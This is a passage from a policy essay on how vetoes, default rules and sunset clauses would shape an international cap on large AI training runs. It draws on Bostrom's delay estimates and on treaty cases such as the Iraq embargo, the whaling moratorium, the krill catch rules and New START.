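The other assumption is that refusing means never launching, but a veto under a restrictive default may only postpone a system. Suppose refusing means waiting one year, during which safety research removes the danger. Each person loses about 34 expected years of life by waiting, because about 2.5 per cent of people die during the year and lose centuries each. In a catastrophe now, each person would lose about 1,366. Refusing is then better whenever the risk is above 34/1,400, or 2.4 per cent. The same arithmetic gives these thresholds for longer waits.

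| How long the refusal lasts | Risk above which refusing is better |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4% |
| 10 years | 21% |
| 50 years | 69% |
| Forever | 97% |

All four come from Bostrom's life expectancies, so they count only people now alive. They also assume that the wait removes all the danger. If it removed only part, each threshold for a temporary refusal would be higher. The case for refusing a system with, say, a 10 per cent risk therefore holds for a wait of a year or two but not for a wait of ten years.

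Bostrom's more detailed models also tend to favour short waits. In one, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is a tenth, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and pause before full deployment. A treaty that caps training imposes the delay earlier, when he thinks a month of waiting adds less safety.

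How much a delay reduces risk also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody can yet measure. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows its original development path. The losses from the delay are smaller than one might expect because the company's computing power doubles every six months. Research that would have taken half of its computing takes only an eighth if the company starts a year late. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to keep monthly risk within a set limit and the delay within twelve months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

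Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's guesses, and if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as they imply, no plan can stay within both limits. The twelve-month limit exists because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. An agency that also bound the rival could allow more time, which would help if the research were slow.

### When a refusal becomes permanent

A wrong ban may also be irreversible, and the argument for it weakens the longer it lasts. According to Bostrom, a short pause could backfire by hardening into a permanent ban, or governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. Officials may prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a wait of some decades, and their successors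 may feel the same.

Bostrom thinks competition would normally end delays in AI development, but he worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing. Under a tightly enforced global ban, development could not continue anywhere. Vetoes add to the danger by making the ban harder to end. Some existing treaty bans have proved hard to lift, and states that expected a permanent ban might not join at all.

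The usual reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is true, but when two parties each hold a veto, either can keep a ban in place for as long as it wants, possibly for decades. Bostrom suggests, as one possibility, a narrower arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. He does not think his models alone support any particular policy.

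A restrictive default also lets developers overcome mistaken refusals if they may apply again. Suppose each of the two states judges every application afresh, with the same independent 20 per cent chance of error. Within three applications, a safe system has a 95 per cent chance of being allowed and a dangerous one a 12 per cent chance. Under a permissive default, a single round of decisions allows a safe system 96 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 36 per cent of the time. Three tries under the restrictive default therefore let through almost as many safe systems and far fewer dangerous ones.

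The advantage shrinks with repeated applications, since a dangerous system would have a 34 per cent chance of approval by the tenth. It also depends on each application including new evidence. States reviewing the same results would probably repeat their mistake, and a state that refused out of self-interest would refuse every time.

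## Rules one state can keep in place and rules one state can keep out

The veto in the UN Security Council has both blocked new sanctions and kept existing ones in place. A substantive resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. In July 2008 the Council considered a draft resolution that would have imposed an arms embargo on Zimbabwe, and a travel ban and asset freeze on people who had taken part in violence around that year's elections. According to Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015), China and Russia vetoed the draft, so no sanctions followed. By contrast, the Council placed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date. France and Russia later wanted to ease it, but ending it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. The embargo lasted until 2003.

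China and Russia could keep UN sanctions off Zimbabwe with a veto because none were in force yet, and the United States and Britain could use their vetoes to keep the embargo on Iraq in place because it had no end date.

In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron coined the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to keep a Security Council resolution in force. The Charter has no special procedure for ending a resolution, so the Council has to pass another one. As the law professor Jean Galbraith explains in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, all five permanent members must support the new resolution or at least not veto it. Caron suggested that the Council could include an easier way to end a resolution when it first passed it, but a lawyer at one permanent member's mission was "quick and dismissive" when he raised the idea. The Council did not give single states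 the power to end parts of a resolution until 2015, in its resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

Voting records miss many cases in which a state blocks a new rule or the repeal of an existing one. Diplomats call it a "hidden" or "pocket" veto when the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote, and Security Council Report notes that such cases are very hard to document. Reverse vetoes, which block a repeal, are probably even harder to count, since few governments would propose a repeal that is sure to fail. For example, no permanent member ever cast a recorded veto to keep the Iraq embargo.

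Three of the rules in this table were already in force when some states wanted, or may have wanted, to change them. The other two never came into being.

| Rule | Agreement needed for change | Default | Who blocked change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade embargo on Iraq, 1990–2003 | Nine Council votes and no veto | Embargo stays | Mainly the United States and Britain |
| Ban on commercial whaling, since the mid-1980s | Three quarters of votes cast | Ban stays | Anti-whaling states together |
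| Ban on mining in Antarctica, since 1998 | All the states that govern Antarctica jointly | Ban stays | Nobody has needed to |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 states | No specific rule | Russia, with the United States also opposed |
| Inspections for biological weapons, 2001 | Consensus | No inspections | The United States |

### The embargo on Iraq

All five permanent members voted for the embargo four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, a resolution of April 1991 kept it and made relief depend largely on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council left unclear what would count as compliance. MERIP (1995), a research group that covers the Middle East, argued that this ambiguity gave each permanent member a reverse veto, because all five had to agree that Iraq had met the objectives and each could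 decide for itself what the objectives were.

President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister John Major used that freedom when they said several times that the sanctions must stay until Saddam Hussein had fallen, although no resolution required his removal. Both governments had softened this position by 1993, but in 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright again rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons. France and Russia, by contrast, encouraged Iraq after it decided in late 1993 to press for a complete end to sanctions instead of discussing limited oil sales. A government has less reason to comply if it expects one state to keep sanctions in place regardless, so the reverse veto probably made the embargo less useful for disarming Iraq.

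Iraq's own conduct, as well as American and British vetoes, made it harder to lift the sanctions. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspectors while the Council was preparing a comprehensive review of its case. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, complained that Iraq had broken an understanding that had opened the way to lifting the sanctions. After that, even Russia, a sympathetic permanent member, found it hard to argue for relief.

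The embargo also changed in ways that every permanent member could accept. Under an "oil-for-food" programme agreed in the mid-1990s, Iraq sold oil and spent the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods under UN supervision. As in the bargaining model, the veto holders agreed to depart from the default. The United States and Britain wanted less criticism of the embargo's effects on civilians, and France and Russia wanted more trade, so an exception suited all four, whereas complete repeal suited only France and Russia.

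The Council lifted the civilian trade sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein. American investigators reported the following year that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The embargo had therefore stayed in place for more than a decade after much of what it was meant to remove was gone. It had also made rearmament harder by cutting Iraq's income, and Iraq had done much to create the uncertainty about its weapons by destroying them in secret and obstructing inspectors. The embargo left ordinary Iraqis short of food and medicine, and researchers still disagree about how many died.

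A reverse veto can preserve a permission as easily as a prohibition. In November 1990 the Council authorised states to use force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, again without an end date. The United States cited that resolution as part of its legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003. Galbraith presumes that the Council would have ended the authorisation long before then if the resolution had included an easier way to do so. In an AI agency, a one-off approval for a large training run could likewise outlive its purpose if it had no end date and both veto holders had to agree to withdraw it.

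States can also deny that an entrenched rule still applies. In the 1960s the Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence. In December 1979, once the colony had returned to British authority, Britain wrote to the Council that its obligation to apply the sanctions had ended. Nine days later the Council called for an end to the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining. Britain had in effect skipped the vote that the reverse veto should have made necessary. It was able to do this partly because most governments agreed that the reason for the sanctions was gone.

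### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, which manages whaling under a 1946 treaty, sets catch limits in a schedule attached to the treaty. Changing the schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. They promised to reassess the moratorium by 1990 and consider other limits then, but the zero limit would remain unless they voted to change it. The members could not agree on new limits in 1990 or afterwards, so the limit stayed at zero.

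Scientific progress did not end the zero limits on commercial whaling either. In 1994 the Commission accepted its scientific committee's method for calculating how many whales hunters could take without endangering a stock. The members never agreed on the inspection rules that were to accompany it, so the Commission never used the method to set a commercial limit. A state that opposed all whaling had no reason to hurry those talks, because the limits stayed at zero as long as there was no agreement.

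In 2006 the members passed a resolution declaring the moratorium no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. The resolution had no legal effect, because lifting the moratorium required three quarters of the votes. In September 2018 Japan proposed to allow commercial hunting of abundant whale stocks again, in a package that would also have made future limits easier to adopt. The proposal lost by 27 votes to 41, with 2 abstentions, when it needed 51 of the 68 votes cast. Japan announced in December that it was leaving. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its whalers began commercial hunting the next day.

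The moratorium kept most commercial whaling from returning, which gave depleted stocks time to recover, although several species were already protected and some have recovered much better than others. It also led Japan to leave the Commission, which lost one of its most important members and its authority over Japan's catches. But Japan's departure also benefited its opponents, because Japan then stopped the Antarctic hunts it had carried out for years under an exemption for scientific research and confined its whaling to its own waters.

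Other states got round the ban without leaving for good. The treaty lets any member opt out of a new limit by objecting within a set period. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993 while remaining a member. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection in 1986, when the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters, and could not renew it. Iceland missed the chance to object, left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. The restriction was therefore locked in for Japan but optional for Norway, which had kept its objection.

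### What a single veto would have changed

No state has a veto in the Whaling Commission, so the moratorium is a hard case for the idea of a rule that one state can keep in place. Blocking a change takes more than a quarter of the votes cast. In 2018 that meant 18 votes, and opponents of Japan's proposal had 41, enough to win under simple majority rule as well. Japan's defeat is therefore weak evidence of the three-quarters rule's effect. The 2006 vote is better evidence, because a bare majority thought the moratorium was no longer needed and it stayed in force anyway.

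The 1982 whaling moratorium passed with one vote more than the 24 it needed, which was three quarters of the 32 cast. The United States voted for it and the Soviet Union voted against it. If both had held vetoes at the time, the Soviet veto would have stopped the moratorium. If both had instead acquired vetoes the day after the vote, the United States alone could have kept the moratorium in place, even if every other member had wanted to allow whaling again.

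A single veto also changes whom the opponents have to persuade. Under the three-quarters rule, each side benefits from recruiting members. Thirty-seven states took part in the 1982 vote and seventy in the 2018 vote, and critics accused Japan of using development aid to win small countries' support. With an American veto, recruitment would have been pointless, but a new government in Washington could have immediately stopped protecting the moratorium. If the United States and China held the only vetoes over an AI cap, other countries could not stop them from loosening it together, as they could if a large enough minority of members were able to block changes.

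A permanent member of the Security Council can keep a rule in place by vetoing any change to it (the reverse veto), but a rule can also survive because too few members vote to change it. In 1991 the Council placed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia, which left the Bosnian government short of weapons when war reached it. A June 1993 proposal to exempt Bosnia won six votes, three short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed whether or not any permanent member was prepared to veto it.

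### The Antarctic mining ban

Single states have much more power over the ban on mining in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, the states that do substantial research there, govern the continent together. In 1988 they negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not ratify it, and it could not take effect without Australia, which claims a large part of the continent. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol in Madrid that prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. It came into force in January 1998.

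Until 2048 the consultative parties can change the Antarctic mining ban only by unanimous agreement. From then on, any of them can call for a conference to review the protocol. The conference could adopt a change by a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change would take effect only after three quarters of the consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 of those states, which include the United States, Russia and China. The parties would also need a binding system in place to decide whether any mining was acceptable. The ban has no expiry date, although press reports sometimes claim that it expires in 2048.

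The United States would not sign the protocol without a way to leave it. If a conference adopts a change and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave two years later. Any one of the 26 states could therefore block a change to the ban but could not make the others stay. A state that wanted to mine could not use this exit on its own, though, because a conference would first have to adopt the change, and seven of the 26 states could prevent that.

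So far the ban has protected Antarctica at little cost to anyone, because deep ice, distance and cheaper deposits elsewhere make mining there unattractive. No government has seriously tried to repeal it, so the procedure for keeping it in place is untested. The protocol does show that rival powers will accept a restrictive default, and give each other a veto over its removal, when the activity they give up is not yet worth much to them. Large training runs, by contrast, are already worth a great deal to American and Chinese companies.

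### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. No protocol sets specific limits on autonomous weapons, and all 128 parties to the convention must agree to adopt one.

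The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the dispute forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Procedural decisions required consensus, as substantive ones did, so one objector could use up the week before delegates started on the text.

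Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the blocking then continued word by word. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they dropped the reference to binding elements too. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

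The delegates finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told reporters about closed meetings, but the other reports support its main points. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He also called the result a significant achievement for disarmament after more than ten years of talks.

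Because the default was permissive, Russia did not need to offer anything in return for these concessions. If the conference had failed, states could have gone on building autonomous weapons, which suited Russia. The supporters of a treaty would have lost even the promise of more talks, so they had reason to accept almost any text that Russia would sign. Russia had reason to sign only a text that committed it to nothing. The new mandate also requires consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still block whatever the talks produce.

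Great powers and smaller states alike were divided over a new protocol. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*, lists China and Iran among the states that supported one or were open to it, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats involved in the talks told *The Guardian* that American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks. The United States still got what it wanted without having to be the last to refuse. When the default is permissive, reluctant states can leave the blocking to the most stubborn one, so it is hard to know how many of them would have blocked a binding rule if Russia had not.

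The convention can produce restrictions when no important military power wants to keep the weapon. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies depended on them. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, though it did not ban any weapon. Antena 3 repeats a claim that the convention has produced no new weapons law in thirty years, which leaves out the 2003 protocol.

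States that want a rule can also leave the consensus body and write one elsewhere. After talks under the convention failed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, a group of governments agreed in 2008 on a separate treaty banning them. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A state can escape a restriction by leaving a body, as Japan did, but a rule written elsewhere binds only the states that join it. An AI cap made this way would be of little use if the United States or China stayed out.

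### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In the mid-1990s the members formed a group to negotiate a protocol that would make compliance easier to check. The group worked by consensus, and by the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had put together a complete text under which states would declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them.

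In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that changes to the text could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats, because a weapons programme can look much like legitimate research, and that it would put American defence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiations stopped. At the end of that year, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year because they could not agree on a final document. They later settled for regular meetings of experts and officials.

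The defaults under this treaty were a ban on weapons and no inspections, and both were hard to change. No state could remove the ban without the other members' agreement, and any one state could block inspections. The result was a strict ban, but no international body could check whether states complied. An AI agency could end up the same way if its founding treaty capped training but left inspections for its members to agree on later.

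The American objections had some merit. Biological research is hard to inspect, and a weak protocol might have cleared countries that were cheating. Some other governments also disliked parts of the text, and the American refusal meant they never had to accept or reject it. The episode shows that one government was able to keep inspections out, but not that the protocol would have passed, or worked, had the United States agreed to it.

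### Defaults that states chose themselves

The Oregon school districts inherited their defaults, but governments wrote the defaults in these treaties with their own interests in mind. Few governments wanted to mine Antarctica in 1991, so they banned mining there, while several military powers wanted autonomous weapons and refused to ban them. Comparing the two cases would overstate the effect of the default, because the difference came partly from what the states wanted at the start.

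Cases in which states changed their minds after the default was set are better evidence. France and Russia voted for the Iraq embargo in 1990 and favoured relief within a few years, but the embargo remained. A majority in the Whaling Commission turned against the moratorium in 2006, but it also remained. Either rule would have been much more likely to end if it had needed regular renewal. The Iraq embargo might still not have ended in 1995, though, because the United States and Britain would have bargained harder over a rule that was about to lapse.

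The Security Council sanctions also differ from an AI cap because they mainly restrict a third country, so a permanent member usually loses little by keeping them in place. But the sanctions on Rhodesia cut the United States off from a source of chrome, a metal used in making steel. From 1972 it imported Rhodesian chrome under a law passed by Congress, while the sanctions formally stayed in force. A veto that prevents a rule's repeal therefore does not ensure that the veto holder obeys the rule.

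The cases leave out restrictions that governments never adopted because they feared being unable to remove them. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that Council members can be wary of letting a resolution pass because it is difficult to undo. A rule abandoned for this reason leaves little trace, since its opponents may never have to veto it. The existing entrenched rules are therefore an unrepresentative sample, since they include only rules that enough governments were willing to risk adopting.

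## Rules that expire unless they are renewed

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless the members renew it. Until that date, the rule restricts everyone, just as a permanent ban would. But because the rule expires by default, one member with a veto can end the restriction by refusing to renew it.

In the bargaining example, China prefers a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and the United States prefers 10²⁹. A permanent cap of 10²⁵ is locked in. If the cap expires, the default is 10²⁹, in effect no cap, so the United States gets what it wants by doing nothing.

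A sunset clause can also weaken a cap that survives. If the United States preferred 27, a permanent cap of 25 would still be locked in. But at a renewal date, the United States could propose 27, which is a hundred times looser, and China would accept it to avoid 29.

### The North Korea panel

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons in 2006, with no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of eight experts to investigate violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel's mandate lasted only about a year at a time, and the Council renewed it every year until 2023.

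In March 2024 the United States circulated a draft to renew the panel's mandate again. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but no revised text emerged. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date, and their supporters would not agree. Thirteen members then voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft. The mandate ran out at the end of April.

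The same five states could veto decisions on both the sanctions and the panel. Russia could end the panel by itself because the panel needed renewal, but it could not end the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed a repeal. The United States could not tighten the sanctions either. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American draft for stricter sanctions that the other thirteen members supported.

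Russia might have objected to the panel more than to the sanctions, since the experts had begun to look into reports of North Korean arms reaching Russia. If so, the outcomes may have differed partly because of what Russia wanted, and not only because of the defaults. But Russia also asked for an expiry date on the sanctions, which suggests that it would have used one to end them. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the veto arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine sanctions that Russia had once supported.

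The UN sanctions on North Korea still bind every member state, but the UN no longer has a panel of independent investigators to report violations. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate. If an AI agency's cap were permanent but its inspectors' mandate had to be renewed, a state that disliked the cap could leave it in place and veto the renewal.

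### The krill rules

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its 27 members, 26 states and the European Union, decide by consensus, so each has a veto. The largest catch is krill, small shrimp-like animals eaten by whales, seals and penguins. Companies turn krill into omega-3 supplements and fish-farm feed.

CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) is one of two rules that limited the krill catch in the Atlantic sector. It allows up to 5.61 million tonnes a season in principle, but holds the catch to 620,000 tonnes, the "trigger level", until members agree how to divide the larger amount among small areas. The measure has no end date, so the lower limit stays if they cannot agree.

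The other rule spread those 620,000 tonnes across four subareas so that the fleet would not deplete the feeding grounds of any one group of predators. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2021), vessels could take up to 25 per cent from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, 45 per cent from each of two other subareas and 15 per cent from the last. Because the shares add up to 130 per cent, the fleet had some choice about where to fish. The rule would expire at the end of the season unless members agreed on an update. CCAMLR's *Interim distribution of the trigger level in the fishery for Euphausia superba* (2023) shows that members adopted the rule for two years in 2009, then renewed it for three, two and five years, and from 2021 for one year at a time.

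At the October 2024 meeting, negotiators tried to combine higher catch limits with a marine protected area off the Peninsula. Most members would raise the limits only if they got the protected area, and China wanted to separate the two. When the package failed, the chair proposed renewing the distribution rule for another year. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) reports that China and Russia blocked the renewal. The CCAMLR report of the meeting records China's view that the rule's expiry was "a natural outcome of its text". China and Russia both argued that the 620,000-tonne limit was precautionary enough. Even the association of krill-fishing companies called the lapse undesirable.

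China had also been pushing to lift the 620,000-tonne limit, according to Bloom and colleagues. Neither China nor Norway, whose fleet catches the most krill, could do that alone. In October 2025 Norway proposed a limit of nearly 1.2 million tonnes and failed, as did a proposal by the EU and others to replace the lapsed rule, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). At the October 2026 meeting, Norway again failed to get a higher limit, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, and members again failed to agree on spreading the catch, according to *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ* from Fishnews, a Russian fishing-industry site.

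The fleet responded within one season. The table shows the catch in tonnes, from CCAMLR's fishery report, and the maximum the old rule would have allowed in each subarea.

| Season | Antarctic Peninsula | South Orkney Islands | South Georgia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the old rule | 155,000 | 279,000 | 279,000 | 620,000 |
| 2023 | 153,587 | 184,836 | 85,780 | 424,203 |
| 2024 | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
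| 2025 | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

From 2013 to 2024, the Peninsula catch was between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every season, close to the limit of 155,000. In 2025 it more than doubled. Monthly figures show that vessels passed the old limit in May and caught about 179,000 tonnes more in the following months. The total catch then reached the overall trigger level for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025.

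The lapse probably does not explain the whole change. The total catch had been rising for years, and the drop near South Georgia may partly reflect where the krill were. But the catch near the Peninsula stayed close to its limit for twelve seasons, then jumped in the first season without it, which is hard to explain without the lapse. According to The Fish Site, which covers fish farming, CCAMLR's scientific committee concluded that the concentration of fishing was "not precautionary".

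The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026) reports that the fleet reached 620,000 tonnes again in 2026 and that the season ended on 12 August. In the industry's more reassuring account, Aqua Culture Asia Pacific's *Antarctic krill fishery set to close this week* (2026), vessels worked across about 1,000 kilometres and two subareas, and took nearly 90 per cent of the Peninsula catch after 1 April, outside the penguin breeding season. Companies also still observe voluntary buffer zones around penguin colonies. They can drop these at any time, but they cannot exceed the trigger level without the consent of every CCAMLR member.

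Members can also disagree about what the default is once a rule has lapsed. Since the 2021/22 season, Russia has refused to agree to a catch limit for toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish, around the British-held island of South Georgia. Fishing continued without a limit in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Russia's scientists say the fishery is closed and the catches were illegal, while Britain told the 2024 meeting that members had never agreed they were illegal. A treaty that lets a cap on AI training expire should therefore specify whether an older cap, a stricter one or none applies the next day.

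### New START and the ban on digital duties

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) more closely resembles an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because its only two members were rivals. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to days before the treaty would have ended.

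After that, the treaty could not be extended again. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that neither country now has a legally binding limit on its deployed strategic weapons. President Trump had said in January, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026). After it expired, he called the treaty badly negotiated. He wants a new one, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his government wants China in the talks.

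Russia had already suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and inspections had stopped before that. States can also leave treaties that don't expire. The 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019 after giving six months' notice. But it had to announce that withdrawal and state its reasons, whereas it could end the New START limits by letting them expire.

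Two medium-sized economies ended a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule that the United States wanted to keep. In 1998 members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films sent online, and they regularly renewed the promise. At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 164 members agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030, but the WTO decides by consensus, and Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension, according to the US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) traces the stalemate to a dispute over the length of the extension. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) dates the lapse to 30 March and calls it the first since 1998.

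The practical effect has been small so far. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), from the Canadian research institute IISD, countries are unlikely to start charging duties at once because of the practical difficulties. The accounting firm PwC (2026) reports that 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade are going ahead with a separate agreement that keeps the ban among themselves. They can do this because, unlike supporters of an AI cap, they gain from the ban even if large economies stay out.

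| Rule that lapsed | In force | Who refused | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on North Korea | 2009–2024 | Russia | The sanctions |
| Distribution of the krill catch | 2009–2024 | China and Russia | The 620,000-tonne limit |
| New START limits | 2011–2026 | United States | No binding limits |
| Ban on digital duties | 1998–2026 | Brazil and Turkey | A pledge among 66 members |

Each of these rules lasted more than fourteen years, so a sunset clause does not necessarily make a restriction short-lived. These are also only the rules that ended, and many other renewable rules are still in force. But all four lapsed between March 2024 and March 2026, when relations among the great powers were bad. A renewable rule that comes up for renewal during such a period needs everyone's consent to continue, while a permanent rule can stay in force without a new agreement.

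### Why states choose fixed terms

Despite this weakness, fixed terms are common. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that roughly half had a limited duration. In her model, states prefer a fixed term when they dislike risk and are unsure how an agreement will turn out, and an open-ended one when renegotiation is expensive. The data supported both predictions.

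A fixed term lets states try an arrangement, see who gains and who loses from it, and bargain again with better information. It also makes consent easier, since a government risks less by accepting a limit that will end on its own. Both reasons apply strongly to AI, because nobody can say what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will prevent, or what states will give up for it, five years from now. The drawback is that states must renegotiate, and talks between rivals over a technology they both want to lead will be slow and may fail.

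The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of Koremenos's cases, shows how learning can work. It took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it for a further period or permanently. In 1995 the members made it permanent. The decision required a majority of the parties, so no single government could end the treaty by withholding consent.

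States can also learn that they no longer want a rule. The krill rule was an interim measure to give scientists time to develop a better one, but fifteen years of research did not produce a replacement that every member would accept. By then Chinese companies had invested in more efficient vessels, so a strict rule would have cost them more than it had in 2009.

### Rising majorities

A rule that becomes harder to renew over time falls between a permanent rule and one that a single member can end. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed this in *The Emergency Constitution* for the special powers that a government might take after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could approve the powers at first. They would lapse after two months unless 60 per cent voted to continue them, and the threshold would rise to 70 per cent two months later and to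 80 per cent for each two-month extension after that. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and each later one needs 60 per cent.

In a hypothetical AI agency with a council of twenty states, the same steps would require 11, 12, 14 and then 16 votes to renew a restriction. It would take ten reluctant states to end the restriction at the first vote, but only five from the fourth vote onwards. A few objectors could not end it early on, but it would later need broad support, so a small majority could not keep renewing it out of habit.

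Ackerman designed the scheme for powers that should end, so it suits an emergency pause on a class of training runs. Each time the pause comes up for renewal, its supporters have to persuade more members that the danger is real. The scheme suits a general cap less well. If the danger from AI grows as chips get cheaper and developers learn to do more with them, rising majorities would make the cap harder to renew as the need for it grew.

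The scheme also needs enough voters for the percentages to be meaningful, and an agency in which the United States and China each hold a veto effectively has two. Such an agency could instead change whose consent it needs over time. For example, it could keep the cap for the first six years unless both states agreed to end it, and then let either state end it alone.

### A cap renewed every two years

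If the United States and China agreed to a cap that ended after two years unless both renewed it, they would have to renew it nine times to keep it for twenty years. Each American president would face about two renewals in a four-year term, and an opponent of the cap could campaign on letting it lapse. China's leadership changes less often, but its interests could change just as fast if its companies took the lead or fell far behind.

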